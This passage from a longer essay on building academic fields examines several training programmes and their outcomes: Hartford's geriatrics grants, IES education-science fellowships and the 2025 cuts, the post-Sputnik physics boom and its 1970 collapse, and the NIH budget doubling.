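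Of the 45 former participants who replied, 39 said the programme had helped them build a professional network, 29 said it had helped them publish and 25 said it had helped them teach. These are opinions, and people who had given up on gerontology were probably less likely to answer. The ranking still suggests that students in a small field most lack contact, in their own departments, with others who work on the same subject. A few days at a conference can provide that contact for much less than the cost of a doctoral place.

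### More professors, but too few geriatricians

Geriatrics succeeded as an academic subject. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, came to recognise it as a specialty. Volk thought one of the biggest effects of Hartford's money was helping researchers win government grants, which kept many of the fellows and junior faculty in the field. Medical schools added courses, partly to compete for research money and partly because Hartford had worked with licensing bodies to add questions about older patients to their exams.

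The number of practising geriatricians did not grow accordingly. In 2016 Volk estimated that the United States needed about 20,000 geriatric specialists and had fewer than 7,000. This is one informed person's estimate, and he had spent years trying to close the gap. He pointed out that doctors had to train for an extra year to enter the specialty and then earned less than in many others.

Better teaching cannot do much about that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra training raises a doctor's pay by $100,000 a year in one specialty and by $10,000 in geriatrics. An inspiring professor of geriatrics then has to persuade a student to give up $90,000 a year for the rest of a career. Some students will, but adding a second inspiring professor does not reduce the amount they give up. Economists would expect employers to raise pay in a specialty with so many unfilled places. If they don't,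 the country needs more geriatricians than anyone is willing to pay for.

To get around the problem, Volk suggested that geriatricians teach heart and kidney specialists how to treat older patients. This would use the professors Hartford had helped to train and would not require anyone to accept lower pay.

Hartford and Whitaker both gave grants to junior faculty, made a smaller number of awards to students, and paid for university centres and new courses. Both were also patient enough to wait for government funders to join in. Their graduates faced very different job markets. Biomedical engineers could go into industry, which took a third of new PhDs by the late 2010s. In social work, according to Hartford, universities wanted to hire more new faculty than there were doctoral graduates looking for full-time academic posts, so an extra graduate was likely to find one. Hartford expected retirements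 to make the shortage worse. In geriatric medicine, too few people were willing to take the jobs on the terms offered, and more academic awards could not change that.

### What Muehlhauser concluded from cases like these

In a 2017 study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety, Muehlhauser treated Hartford as a typical case. Hartford funded most of the obvious approaches, and many worked well while some disappointed. He had little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without Hartford, but he found it hard to judge how efficiently it had spent the money.

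Muehlhauser found another example of funded training among conservative and free-market legal scholars. Henry Manne, who built up the economic study of law in American universities, ran a fellowship that supported economics students through a law degree. Of the 33 fellows, 16 (48%) got academic posts, mostly in law schools. That is close to the 47% in Hartford's programme, though nobody compared Manne's fellows with the students he rejected. Manne also taught economics to working law professors in seminars lasting several weeks, which added supervisors sooner than training new scholars would have.

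Muehlhauser also looked at cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects atom by atom. Both fields stayed small. Their advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of established scientists in neighbouring fields, who then kept them out. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. The warning is still plausible, because a new field usually needs departments in neighbouring fields to supervise its first students.

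Muehlhauser's main source on Hartford's funding was his conversation with Volk, so his favourable verdict is not independent of the foundation's own account.

How he chose his cases matters more. He began with existing collections of stories about philanthropy, including one called "Philanthropy's Success Stories", and preferred cases with good histories to read. This invites survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by the attempts that lasted long enough to be recorded. If 20 foundations had paid for fellowships and professorships in 20 young fields and 15 of the fields had faded away, historians would mostly have written about the other five, even though all 20 had used the same methods. Finding that these methods "often work" therefore shows that a field can grow with their help, but not how often it does. Measuring that would require a list of every field that funders tried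 to build, including those with no written history.

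## Education science: the United States programme for doctoral fellows since 2004

In 2002 Congress created the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the US Department of Education, and directed it to strengthen the country's capacity for scientific research on education. American universities already awarded plenty of education doctorates, but IES thought they trained too few people who could find out whether a teaching method causes pupils to learn more.

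Testing whether a teaching method works takes either an experiment, in which chance decides which classes use the method, or advanced statistics applied to school records. According to the National Academies' *The Future of Education Research at IES* (2022), the Institute of Education Sciences (IES) built its training programmes partly on the assumption that many education researchers lacked the skills for such studies. The National Academies also cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of people with education doctorates go into research. Paying for more ordinary education PhDs would therefore have added few researchers of any kind.

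### Borrowing students and supervisors from other disciplines

In 2004 IES began to pay universities to train doctoral students from psychology, economics, statistics and other disciplines together. These are training grants, although IES calls the students fellows. Each fellow earns a doctorate in an established discipline and also follows a common curriculum in education research.

The Institute of Education Sciences' *Predoctoral Interdisciplinary Research Training Programs in the Education Sciences* sets out what every programme must offer. Fellows get two to five years of support, covering a stipend, tuition, health insurance and research costs. They attend a regular lecture series or seminar, do research with people who work in education, and receive a certificate. The institute later added an apprenticeship of at least a year with a school district or similar organisation.

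Universities could choose their own emphasis. Michigan State, for example, received $4.9 million over seven years to teach fellows to answer education questions with economists' methods, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Interdisciplinary Pre-Doctoral Research Training Program*.

By 2007–08 the median programme had 18.5 fellows and 23 participating faculty members from five departments or other academic units. That is fewer than one fellow per professor, compared with about four students per professor at ARPA's materials laboratories. The professors presumably supervised other students too, so their workload was heavier than this ratio suggests. Still, other departments already had experts in experiments and statistics, so IES did not have to wait for education research to produce its own.

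### What a fellow cost

Between 2004 and 2020, IES made 47 awards to 21 universities, worth almost $209 million in total. These supported more than 1,000 fellows, at an average cost of a little under $209,000 each. Spread over four years, that would be about $52,000 a year, close to the $53,000 a year that NSF pays for its Graduate Research Fellowships, though the IES figure is not adjusted for inflation between 2004 and 2020.

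By 2016 the Institute of Education Sciences (IES) had committed almost $161 million and trained almost 950 fellows, or about $169,000 each. This average probably overstates spending per fellow, because the total includes money for students who had not yet enrolled. Its 2020 awards added $48 million, mostly for later students.

But the average also excludes the other money that a fellow with two years of IES support needed for the rest of the doctorate. Nor does it account for fellows who never finished, or who finished but left education research. Suppose that 90% finish and 77% of those work in education research. Each education researcher then costs $209,000 ÷ (0.9 × 0.77), or about $300,000. If half of them would have entered the field anyway, each additional researcher costs about $600,000. The 77% comes from IES's early results, but the 90% and the half are invented. IES has never had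 a good estimate of the share who would have entered the field anyway, which makes the largest difference to the answer.

### The first 39 graduates

In 2008 the Institute of Education Sciences surveyed its fellows and combined their answers with reports from the programmes' directors. Its report, *Education Research Training Programs*, covers the 233 fellows who had taken part since 2004.

The fellows averaged 626 for verbal and 704 for quantitative reasoning on the GRE, a standard American test for graduate admission, compared with 563 and 642 for doctoral students at the 25 top schools of education. IES had clearly attracted different students from those education schools usually enrolled. But entrance scores can't measure what the training added, and students this good might well have found other funding, as the Whitaker Foundation expected of its own fellows.

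Only 15 of the 233 fellows (6.4%) had left their programmes without a doctorate. Five were still doctoral students at the same university, two had moved to another university, and eight had stopped at a master's degree or dropped out. But the rate was bound to rise, because 189 fellows were active in 2007–08 and many had years of study left.

By summer 2008, 39 fellows had completed their PhDs and found jobs. Sixteen had faculty posts, 13 were postdoctoral or research associates at universities, seven had other jobs in education research, and three worked elsewhere. IES classified 30 of the 39 (77%) as doing education research, including three who combined it with other research.

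That is a high retention rate, but 39 people is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of all future graduates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 90%. They were not a random sample. Of the 37 graduates whom IES listed by name, 16 came from the University of Virginia. Twelve had their PhDs by the end of 2006, although the first fellows had started only in the 2004–05 academic year. Those twelve must have been well into their doctorates when the IES money arrived, so the programme can't have drawn them into doctoral study. It may have steered some of them towards education or supported people already studying it.

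IES did not compare the graduates' careers with anyone else's, although it could have. Abt Associates (2010) compared the degree completion and early careers of graduates from a similar NSF scheme for interdisciplinary doctoral training with those of other science and engineering doctoral students.

The fellows rated their training highly, giving it an average of 4.57 on a five-point scale and their mentoring 4.56. They gave their lowest rating, 3.55, to opportunities to learn grant-writing, although IES's ultimate aim was to train people who could write competitive applications for its research grants. The ratings may be somewhat generous because the fellows had to send their answers directly to the IES official in charge.

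### Why the later results are hard to find

A much larger group had graduated by autumn 2016. The Institute of Education Sciences counted 458 fellows with doctorates and another 105 who had finished the training but not the degree, and it had employment data for 454 former fellows. Its *IES Fellows Follow-Up Survey* has the right questions for measuring retention: whether former fellows have tenure-track jobs, whether they study education and which grants they have won. About three-quarters of the doctoral fellows had answered an earlier round.

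The National Academies wrote in 2022 that the Institute of Education Sciences (IES) had neither published the programme's outcome data nor given them to the review committee. The committee couldn't tell how many fellows had stayed in education research or won IES grants. It recommended that IES choose measures of success and publish the results. In June 2022, 18 years after the first awards, IES hired the research organisation WestEd to identify such measures, according to IES's *Understanding NCER and NCSER's Investments in Research Training*.

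The committee nevertheless thought the training seemed to have succeeded. It cited the large number of participants, favourable testimony, its own members' observations, and the growth in experimental studies of education. That growth is evidence that the field's research had changed, but IES was also funding the studies. Its grants gave researchers with no connection to the fellowships good reason to learn experimental methods, or to hire someone who knew them.

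### One agency paying for people and for research

The Institute of Education Sciences (IES) used research grants to create work for the people it trained. In 2008, six of the 32 graduates who answered the survey had applied to IES for a grant as a leader or co-leader, and another 18 planned to. IES's *Supporting Early Career Researchers* (2016) gives the example of a former fellow at the University of Pennsylvania who was leading an IES-funded study of whether a teaching programme called Zoology One worked.

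The doctoral programme cost an average of about $12 million a year from 2004 to 2020, which is small next to IES's research budget line of $245 million in the year ending September 2025. By funding people and research together, IES could avoid both the wage rises that worried Romer and a surplus of graduates, as long as it kept its grant competitions open.

IES was also the largest federal funder of education research, so students who spent five years training to do the kind of research it wanted were counting on it to still fund that work when they finished.

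### The cuts of 2025

In November 2024 IES invited universities to apply for a new round of training grants by 7 March 2025. The Federal Register's *Applications for New Awards; Research Training Programs in the Education Sciences* (2024) lists five to ten expected awards for doctoral programmes, worth $3 million to $5 million each. At the programme's average cost per fellow, these awards would have paid for roughly 70 to 240 fellows.

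President Trump took office in January. In February, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team cancelled 89 Education Department contracts worth nearly $900 million, most of them apparently at IES, as described in Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025). In March IES closed the training competition without making any awards, along with its main competition for research grants. It then held no competitions for new research or training grants in fiscal 2026, according to AERA's *IES Resumes Research Grant Competitions for FY 2027* (2026). (AERA, the American Educational Research Association, is suing over the cuts.)

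IES also lost most of its staff, going from 191 employees to 30, according to Archana Pyati, writing for the Association of American Universities (AAU). In December 2026 Congress's investigative arm found that the administration had made the cuts without a clear rationale or concrete plans (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows*). By then the department had reversed some of the cuts.

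Congress was still providing money. IES has two years to spend each year's budget, but the White House budget office must release the funds first. In April 2026 the budget office had still not released 55% of the research money for fiscal 2025, according to *FY25 IES Funding* (2026) by Knowledge Alliance, which represents research organisations and later sued to get the money released. The budget office released about $224 million in May. IES finished spending the last $170 million or so just before it expired on 30 September (Lieberman, *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline*, 2026). A funder can therefore spend nearly its whole budget and still leave new graduates with no funding competition to enter for more than a year.

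Someone who started a five-year doctorate with IES support in 2020 would have finished in 2025, during the standstill. American physicists graduated into a similar collapse around 1970. The IES fellows probably had better alternatives than people with narrower training, because a doctorate in economics or statistics is useful to many employers outside education.

The uncertainty also reduced the number of new students. Pyati reports that doctoral admissions fell by 15% at AAU's member universities, which are leading research universities. Several education researchers told AAU that faculty could not admit new students. The 15% covers all disciplines, and other federal research cuts must account for much of it, so it can't be used to estimate how IES's troubles affected education research.

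### The restart, without doctoral places

On 6 August 2026 IES announced about $250 million in new grants for fiscal 2027. It opened the first competitions that day and scheduled its main research grants for a December round. It plans to fund fewer topics, emphasising reading, science and mathematics, and to keep the same priorities through fiscal 2029. That restores some continuity for researchers in those subjects. In *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026), Catherine Bradshaw, dean of education at Johns Hopkins University, said she hoped IES would eventually add subjects such as attendance and mental health.

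IES may also struggle to run the competitions. Sawchuk and Lieberman found it unclear how so few staff would manage the grants, or how IES would organise expert review of the applications after losing its contract for that work in 2025. FABBS's *FY26 Offers Hope for IES and the Science of Reading Hearing* (2026) had already identified the loss of expert staff as a major bottleneck. (FABBS is a federation of scientific societies that study the mind, brain and behaviour.)

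The first round includes training grants but no new doctoral programmes. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Research Training Programs in the Education Sciences* (2026) invites only two kinds of application. One is for courses in research methods for people already working in education research. The other is for grants of up to $500,000, or more at less research-intensive universities, to researchers without tenure who completed their doctorates in April 2019 or later. The second kind could keep in the field some of the people who graduated during the standstill. Hartford's experience suggests that the years just after the dissertation are a good time to help.

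IES made its last doctoral awards in 2020, and the award at the University of Pennsylvania runs until June 2027. Even if IES opened a doctoral competition in 2027 and the first fellows enrolled in 2028, those taking five years would not graduate until 2033.

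## American physics after Sputnik: rapid growth and the collapse of 1970

Half a century before the education researchers' standstill, American physicists went through a larger one. In 1962 the placement service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a federation of physics societies, listed more jobs than candidates. In 1971 it had 1,053 candidates for 53 jobs. Many of those candidates had chosen physics when newspapers and officials were warning that the country had too few scientists.

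### A shortage of scientists, and the money to end it

Warnings about Soviet scientific training began before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) traces them to studies of Soviet education by two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt and Alexander Korol. By DeWitt's count, the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates a year as the United States. DeWitt explained at length why this figure could mislead. For example, many of the Soviet students took correspondence courses with no laboratory work.

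Journalists, officials and leading physicists repeated the ratio without the explanation. The ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. The Soviet lead shrank by a factor of ten when agriculture and health were excluded and science and mathematics were included. In physics, the United States produced twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union.

The National Defense Education Act became law in September 1958 and provided about $1 billion for education in subjects that Congress thought important for defence. In its first four years it paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships, or about 1,750 a year. American universities had been awarding 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined, so Kaiser calculates that the act raised the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by 70%. This estimate is probably too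 high, because some of the fellowships went to other subjects and some fellows never finished.

NASA's managers had a different reason to pay for doctorates, which was to replace the scientists and engineers they hired. Critics said the space programme would crowd out more urgent work by taking these people away from it. A 1962 government report estimated that by 1970 the country would need about 4,000 more doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and physics. In *The Universities*, a chapter of a history of NASA's space science, Newell recalls that the agency "arbitrarily adopted one-fourth of the goal as its fair share". It couldn't manage 1,000 extra doctorates a year, so its university office aimed instead for a steady level of 1,000 trainees.

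These traineeships belonged to the Sustaining University Program, which also paid for laboratories and broad research grants. Universities could choose the topics, provided the research was clearly related to space. By 1965 NASA was spending about $25 million a year on the traineeships. The programme's research grants had a safeguard called step funding. A university received full funding for the first year, two-thirds for the second and one-third for the third, and each annual renewal topped this up again. If NASA stopped renewing a grant, the research group had two years to wind down or find another funder.

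American universities awarded 500 physics PhDs in 1955, 1,000 in 1965 and more than 1,500 in 1970, according to Physics Today (2018). The number peaked in 1971. Supervision capacity also grew. The number of universities awarding physics PhDs rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970, and the number of physics faculty at American colleges of all kinds rose from about 7,100 in 1963 to 10,600 in 1968. The expansion therefore created many of the jobs that its own graduates took.

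Britain and Canada provide a rough comparison. In the decade after Sputnik, the number of physics PhDs grew no faster than that of PhDs in general in Britain, and more slowly in Canada. Kaiser contrasts this with the United States, where the satellite set off a new burst of training. But Koch, in *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970*, found that physics had accounted for about 11% of American doctorates in the natural sciences and engineering for more than 50 years, apart from the wars. Federal money seems to have enlarged American science as a whole without shifting students towards physics from neighbouring subjects. The same was true of materials science, despite ARPA's laboratories.

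### Twenty applicants for every job

The figures below come from Physics Today, except those for 1970, which are Optica's count for the April meeting of the American Physical Society.

| Year | Applicants | Jobs | Applicants per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 449 | 514 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 | 3.9 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 20 |

These ratios make the shortage of jobs look worse than it was. Gruner, in *Why There Is a Job Shortage*, written in June 1970 when he was an NSF official, explained that universities hold back offers when they are unsure of their budgets. If one university delays hiring an assistant professor, the postdoctoral researcher who wants that job stays put, and a graduate student elsewhere can't move into the postdoctoral post. Worried candidates also apply to more places. Heidelberg College in Ohio received 361 inquiries about one physics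 job, according to TIME's *Too Many Doctors*, but many of those people must also have been asking about the same jobs elsewhere.

Surveys of the graduates themselves are more informative. In September 1970, 29% of that year's new physics PhDs who replied to AIP had not yet settled on a job or postdoctoral position. Koch, AIP's director, also reports that in February 1971, 321 of 537 new PhDs had regular jobs, 181 had temporary postdoctoral posts and 35 were unemployed. Two-thirds of those in regular jobs made extensive use of their physics. The 537 included 113 people who had registered with the placement service, so the group probably had more trouble finding work than the average graduate.

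Experienced physicists who lost their posts had a harder time. Europhysics News (1971) reports on an AIP survey of 202 PhDs who had used the placement service in 1970. Only 60% were making extensive use of their physics by November, and close to 40% had left the physics community.

### Why the jobs disappeared so suddenly

Physicists depended for jobs on university teaching, federally funded research and industry, and all three cut their hiring at about the same time. Federal research funding began to fall around 1967, as Defense Department auditors questioned whether basic research on campuses had been worth the money and the Vietnam War competed for the budget. NASA's Sustaining University Program also shrank sharply. Universities had finished expanding for the baby boom, since the number of 22-year-olds levelled off in 1969. Many industrial laboratories shrank or closed.

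Even without the cuts, there would have been too few traditional jobs. Gruner expected universities to award about 6,500 physics PhDs between 1968 and 1973. On generous assumptions, growth in college teaching would create 2,400 posts, and deaths and retirements among physicists would open another 1,300. That left 2,800 graduates to find other work. He estimated that there had been 2,100 to 2,300 new jobs outside teaching in the previous five years, when federal research budgets were growing fast.

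Few jobs opened through retirement because the boom had made physics a young profession. Gruner estimated that only about 650 PhD physicists would die or retire in the five years, one for every ten new graduates. A profession this young depends on growth for nearly all its openings, so a pause in growth is enough to end most hiring.

A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers loses 1% of them each year and grows by 8%. It hires 90 people a year, 80 for new posts and 10 as replacements. If it stops growing, it hires only 10 a year, so openings fall by 89% even though nobody has lost a job. Physics was close to this position, since the number of PhD physicists had grown by about 8% a year during the 1960s.

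Some of this was predictable. In 1965 the economist Allan Cartter forecast that the shortage of college teachers would soon end, and warned against expanding graduate schools on the basis of past growth. Few people acted on his warning. Koch later argued that the forecast was a poor guide to physics because most physicists worked in research and development, where jobs depended more on federal budgets than on student numbers. Still, a university that took Cartter seriously would have hesitated before opening one of the 70 new physics doctoral programmes of the 1960s.

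Students reacted quickly. The number starting graduate work in physics fell by about 20%, and some who had already started gave up. According to a pseudonymous physics blog's reading of AIP's data (doctorpion, 2007), 40% of those who started in 1964 had finished after about six years, compared with 25% of those who started in 1970. The end of draft deferments for graduate students probably accounts for some of both declines.

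By 1980 the yearly number of physics PhDs was 47% below its peak. The number in all subjects had fallen by only 8%.

### The cobweb model

The labour economist Richard Freeman studied how students and salaries adjust in such markets, for physicists in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975) and for engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). In the cobweb model, employers respond to a shortage of physicists by raising salaries. The higher salaries draw more students into doctorates, which take about five years. When these students graduate, there are more of them than employers want at that salary, so salaries fall. New students then avoid physics, which leads to another shortage about five years later. On a graph of salaries against the number of workers, this cycle looks like a cobweb around the point of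 balance.

Take an invented field that normally produces 100 graduates a year, who start on $100,000. With salaries in thousands of dollars, two rules describe it:

Graduates in five years' time = 100 + 2 × (salary now − 100)

Salary now = 100 − 0.4 × (graduates now − 100)

Under the first rule, a salary 1% above normal attracts 2% more students. The 2 is the low end of the range of 2 to 3 that Freeman's *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor* gives for the supply of students to particular professions. Under the second rule, 10% more graduates lower the starting salary by 4%, based on an invented value of 0.4. In year 0, a temporary burst of demand raises the salary to $110,000.

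| Year | Graduates | Starting salary | What new students do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $110,000 | 20% more than usual start |
| 5 | 120 | $92,000 | 16% fewer than usual start |
| 10 | 84 | $106,400 | 13% more than usual start |
| 15 | 113 | $94,900 | 10% fewer than usual start |
| 20 | 90 | $104,100 | 8% more than usual start |

The burst of demand lasted one year, but its effects are still visible 20 years later. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If 10% more graduates lowered salaries by 6% instead, the product would be 1.2 and each swing would be larger than the one before.

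A funder can easily make these swings worse. Suppose the government responds to the shortage in year 0 by paying for 20 extra doctoral places, and all 20 students finish. In year 5 there are 140 graduates and the salary drops to $84,000. If the government then withdraws the extra places, only 68 people graduate in year 10. To reduce the swings, it would have to pay for places when graduates are struggling to find jobs, which is when a legislature is least likely to agree.

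The later history of physics fits the general shape of the simple model, but the timing fits badly. Graduate enrolment recovered in the 1980s to nearly its old peak and then fell again, and by 2002 the yearly number of PhDs was 26% below its 1990s high. In the model the peaks come ten years apart, twice the length of a doctorate. The number of physics PhDs peaked in 1971 and next peaked 23 years later, in 1994, the date given in APS's *How Many Physicists are Enough?*. The upswings coincided with military spending, first after Sputnik and then under President Reagan, and the second downswing with the end of the Cold War, none of which resulted from physicists' salaries.

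The model also fits poorly with the growing share of foreign students. By AIP's count, the yearly number of physics PhDs rose by 45% in the decade to 1992, but the number going to US citizens stayed at about 700. Nearly all the growth came from foreign students, who were comparing an American doctorate with opportunities at home as well as with other American careers.

A panel of the American Physical Society decided against using such a model for its own forecasts. Alpher, Fiske and Porter explain in *Physics manpower* (1980) that government funding changes unpredictably several times before students' reactions to it have taken full effect. A surplus of PhDs also changes demand, because employers start hiring them for jobs that people with lesser degrees used to do. People with PhDs held one-third of physics jobs in the early 1960s and two-thirds by 1980. Kaiser quotes a National Research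 Council panel that found no model had accurately forecast the supply of and demand for scientists.

Kaiser prefers to compare the boom with a speculative bubble, in which excitement attracts money, which creates more excitement. His best evidence is that it happened twice. From 1986, NSF's leaders warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. The study behind this number had projected supply and ignored demand. Congress provided money, and in the 1990s unemployment among PhD scientists and mathematicians reached double digits. The cobweb model still helps explain why training responds too late, but a funder can't use it to predict when the next surplus will come.

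### Teaching quantum mechanics to a crowd

Kaiser has used textbooks, examinations and lecture notes to argue that crowded classes changed how American professors taught quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles. The theory predicts experimental results extremely well, but physicists disagree about what it implies, such as whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it. As classes grew, professors spent more time on calculation and less on these questions. Calculations are quicker to mark than essays, which matters more in a large class.

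Lecture notes and examinations are stronger evidence for this than textbooks, because they record what professors covered and what students had to be able to do. It is less certain that class size was the cause, because many American physicists had spent the war building radar and bombs, and that work might have led them to prefer calculation whatever the class size.

The effect on physicists' breadth is easier to document. In 1928 Berkeley expected its doctoral students to know the whole of physics in general terms. Soon after the Second World War, few departments still expected this. The *Physical Review*, the main American journal, grew from under 5,000 pages in 1951 to over 30,000 in 1974, and its editor complained that authors were writing for a few specialists. Many physicists resisted dividing the journal because they feared this would break up the discipline. In 1965 the publisher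 let members subscribe to half of it, and only 45% kept both halves. The journal was split into four in 1970.

Specialisation normally comes with growth and is often productive, but it made these graduates harder to employ when the jobs disappeared. In 1970 AIP's Arnold Strassenburg reported that industrial employers were complaining about overspecialised PhDs who disdained applied research. In a later survey of physicists in industry, only 9% had written their dissertations in optics, electronics or electromagnetism, although these were among the five most useful specialties for physicists in industry.

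The physics of the 1970s is a good reply to the idea that mass training lowered the field's quality. In that decade, theorists and experimenters put together much of the standard model, which describes the known particles and most of the forces between them. Orzel, in *One Person’s Golden Age Is Another Person’s Catastrophic Crash*, points out how different Kaiser's picture of the period is from the usual one. Both pictures are accurate, because a field's intellectual success depends on what its best-placed researchers discover and is a poor guide to how its new graduates are doing. Nobody knows whether a smaller and more reflective generation would have discovered as much.

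Physicists did return to questions about interpretation. In *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, Kaiser argues that the job crisis pushed some young physicists to the margins of the profession, where they took up the foundations of quantum mechanics, and that their work contributed to quantum information science. It would be odd to credit the funders with this, since the expansion had not provided jobs for most of these physicists.

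### Where the surplus physicists went

During the 1960s, physics gained more than 3,000 PhD holders from other fields and from abroad. In the 1970s, about 10,000 people with physics doctorates left the field, mostly for neighbouring areas of science and engineering, according to Alpher and colleagues. Universities awarded well over 10,000 physics PhDs in that decade, but the number of people with doctorates working in physics was about the same in 1980 as in 1970.

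One of the groups the panel surveyed was 273 assistant professors who had left 17 leading departments without tenure between 1962 and 1975. Only 12% had left physics altogether by 1976. Few had ever been unemployed, and more than 80% were satisfied with how much they could use their training. They had already won jobs at top universities, so they were likely to do better than most.

A survey of people who held postdoctoral posts in 1973 better reflects the experience of an ordinary graduate of the boom. Four years later, a quarter had apparently found tenure-track posts, a quarter were still in postdoctoral or other non-tenure-track academic jobs, and half worked outside universities, mainly in federally funded research centres and industry. Between 10 and 15% had left physics. Most said they would choose physics again, but 30% would have chosen something else, and fewer than half would recommend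 it to others. Nearly two-thirds said their graduate schools had given them inadequate career advice.

Physicists in industry mostly valued their training. Half of the 1,642 who replied to another of the panel's surveys called their background in physics essential to their daily work, and nearly all the others called it useful. But half of the respondents had been graduate students at least 15 years earlier, before the collapse, and the sample would not have included people who had left science entirely.

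Most of the physicists' skills were still useful to the country. Engineering firms, computing and medical physics gained people who could solve hard quantitative problems, though a cheaper degree might have prepared some of them equally well. The National Defense Education Act was meant to strengthen American science and technology in general, and a physicist who became an engineer still served that purpose. But within physics, the doctorates of the 1970s did little more than replace the people who left the field.

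The fall in student numbers reduced the surplus unevenly. By 1980 the number of new PhDs in nuclear physics had fallen to 40% of its peak, and there were signs of a shortage of experimentalists. Theorists, who made up about a third of all new physics PhDs but only a sixth of physicists working outside universities, still had great difficulty finding jobs.

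## Biomedical research in the United States: more money, more trainees, few permanent posts

Students stopped choosing physics when jobs disappeared around 1970, but the number of trainees in American biomedical research kept growing after its funding boom ended a generation later. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After allowing for the rising cost of research, the increase was 66%, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2008), by the economists John Van Reenen and Richard Freeman. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* explains that the size and speed of the increase surprised scientists, so universities had not trained extra people in advance.

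### Why more grants meant more trainees

In a typical American biomedical laboratory, a professor wins the grants, and doctoral students and postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary, supervised posts) do most of the experiments. In *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs* (2013), the pharmacologist Henry Bourne summed up this arrangement as "trainees equal research workforce". A professor who wins another grant needs more people to do the work, and trainees cost less than permanent staff. More research money therefore produces more trainees, whether or not there will be jobs for them later.

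The number of postdocs rose first, because a laboratory can hire one within months. Many had trained abroad and came to the United States to fill temporary posts, according to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*. New American doctorates followed, rising by a third from 5,838 biomedical PhDs in 2000 to 7,797 in 2008 (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023, *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*). *Shaping the Future of Research*, which grew out of a symposium organised by Boston-area postdocs, puts the number of biomedical graduate students at 46,500 in 1993 and almost 71,000 in 2012. The doubling can't explain all of that growth, because some of it came earlier.

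NIH's training awards contributed little to the growth. NIH gave 22% fewer F32s, its main postdoctoral fellowships, in 2008 than in 1998. Applications also fell during the budget doubling, from about 2,100 in 1998 to 1,500 in 2002. Heggeness and colleagues suggest that professors had so much grant money for hiring postdocs that fewer people needed a fellowship.

### After the money stopped growing

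From 2003 Congress kept the budget roughly flat, and by 2015 inflation and rising research costs had removed about a quarter of its buying power, according to *Research Funding*, an editorial that proposed awarding grants partly by lottery. As in physics, much of the hiring had depended on growth. Freeman and Van Reenen found that young researchers who had trained during the boom suffered much of the harm when it ended.

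About 60,000 people applied for NIH research grants in the five years ending in 2003, and about 27,500 won at least one. In the five years ending in 2015, nearly 90,000 applied but the number of winners was the same, according to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*. The share of applicants who won a grant fell from 46% to 31%.

The success rate for each application fell further, from around 30% to the low teens by 2014. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, NIH's former head of external research funding, who left in 2025, puts it at about 10%. The per-application rate overstates the decline in applicants' chances, because professors responded to the squeeze by submitting more applications. By 2007, successful scientists were submitting about two proposals for each award.

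Scientists also waited longer for independence. Their average age when they won their first R01, the standard NIH grant for running a laboratory, rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Statecraft gives the mid-40s as the current age for a first independent award. The rise began long before 1998, so the budget doubling didn't cause it, but it didn't reverse it either.

The share of life-science PhDs with a tenure-track post five years after graduating fell from 17.3% to 10.6%, according to *Shaping the Future of Research*. Even among winners of NIH's elite fellowships who began as postdocs in 1992–94, only 27% held tenured or tenure-track posts eight years later, when the doubling of NIH's budget was well under way.

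Medical schools did hire during the boom, employing 48% more faculty with PhDs in 2004 than in 1993, according to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*. But much of the growth was in "soft money" posts, whose holders have to raise their own salaries from grants. NIH encouraged this by paying universities overheads on those salaries and helping them repay loans for new buildings. NIH's budget depended on an annual vote, whereas ARPA gave long contracts.

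The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories rose steadily after 1999, much as it had before, so the extra money did not lead to an obvious surge in research. A count of papers would not show an improvement in their quality, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought a gradual increase in funding might have achieved more, since costs rise faster when everyone is hiring at once.

### The diagnosis of 2014

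In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014), four prominent scientists (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues) blamed these problems on an assumption that biomedical research would keep growing quickly forever. They argued that a successful professor trains far more scientists than the one needed as a replacement, so the system needs constant growth to employ them.

Biomedical research kept attracting students despite job prospects that would put them off most professions, because foreign applicants often had worse prospects at home and many people want to work on disease. Established scientists had little reason to change a system that supplied them with inexpensive researchers.

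Alberts and colleagues also argued that competition was damaging the science because professors spent their time on grant applications, avoided risky projects and rushed papers into print. This part of their argument is informed opinion, based on what the four had seen and discussed with others. They had no comparison with a less competitive system, and they acknowledged that biology and medicine were, by many measures, in a golden age.

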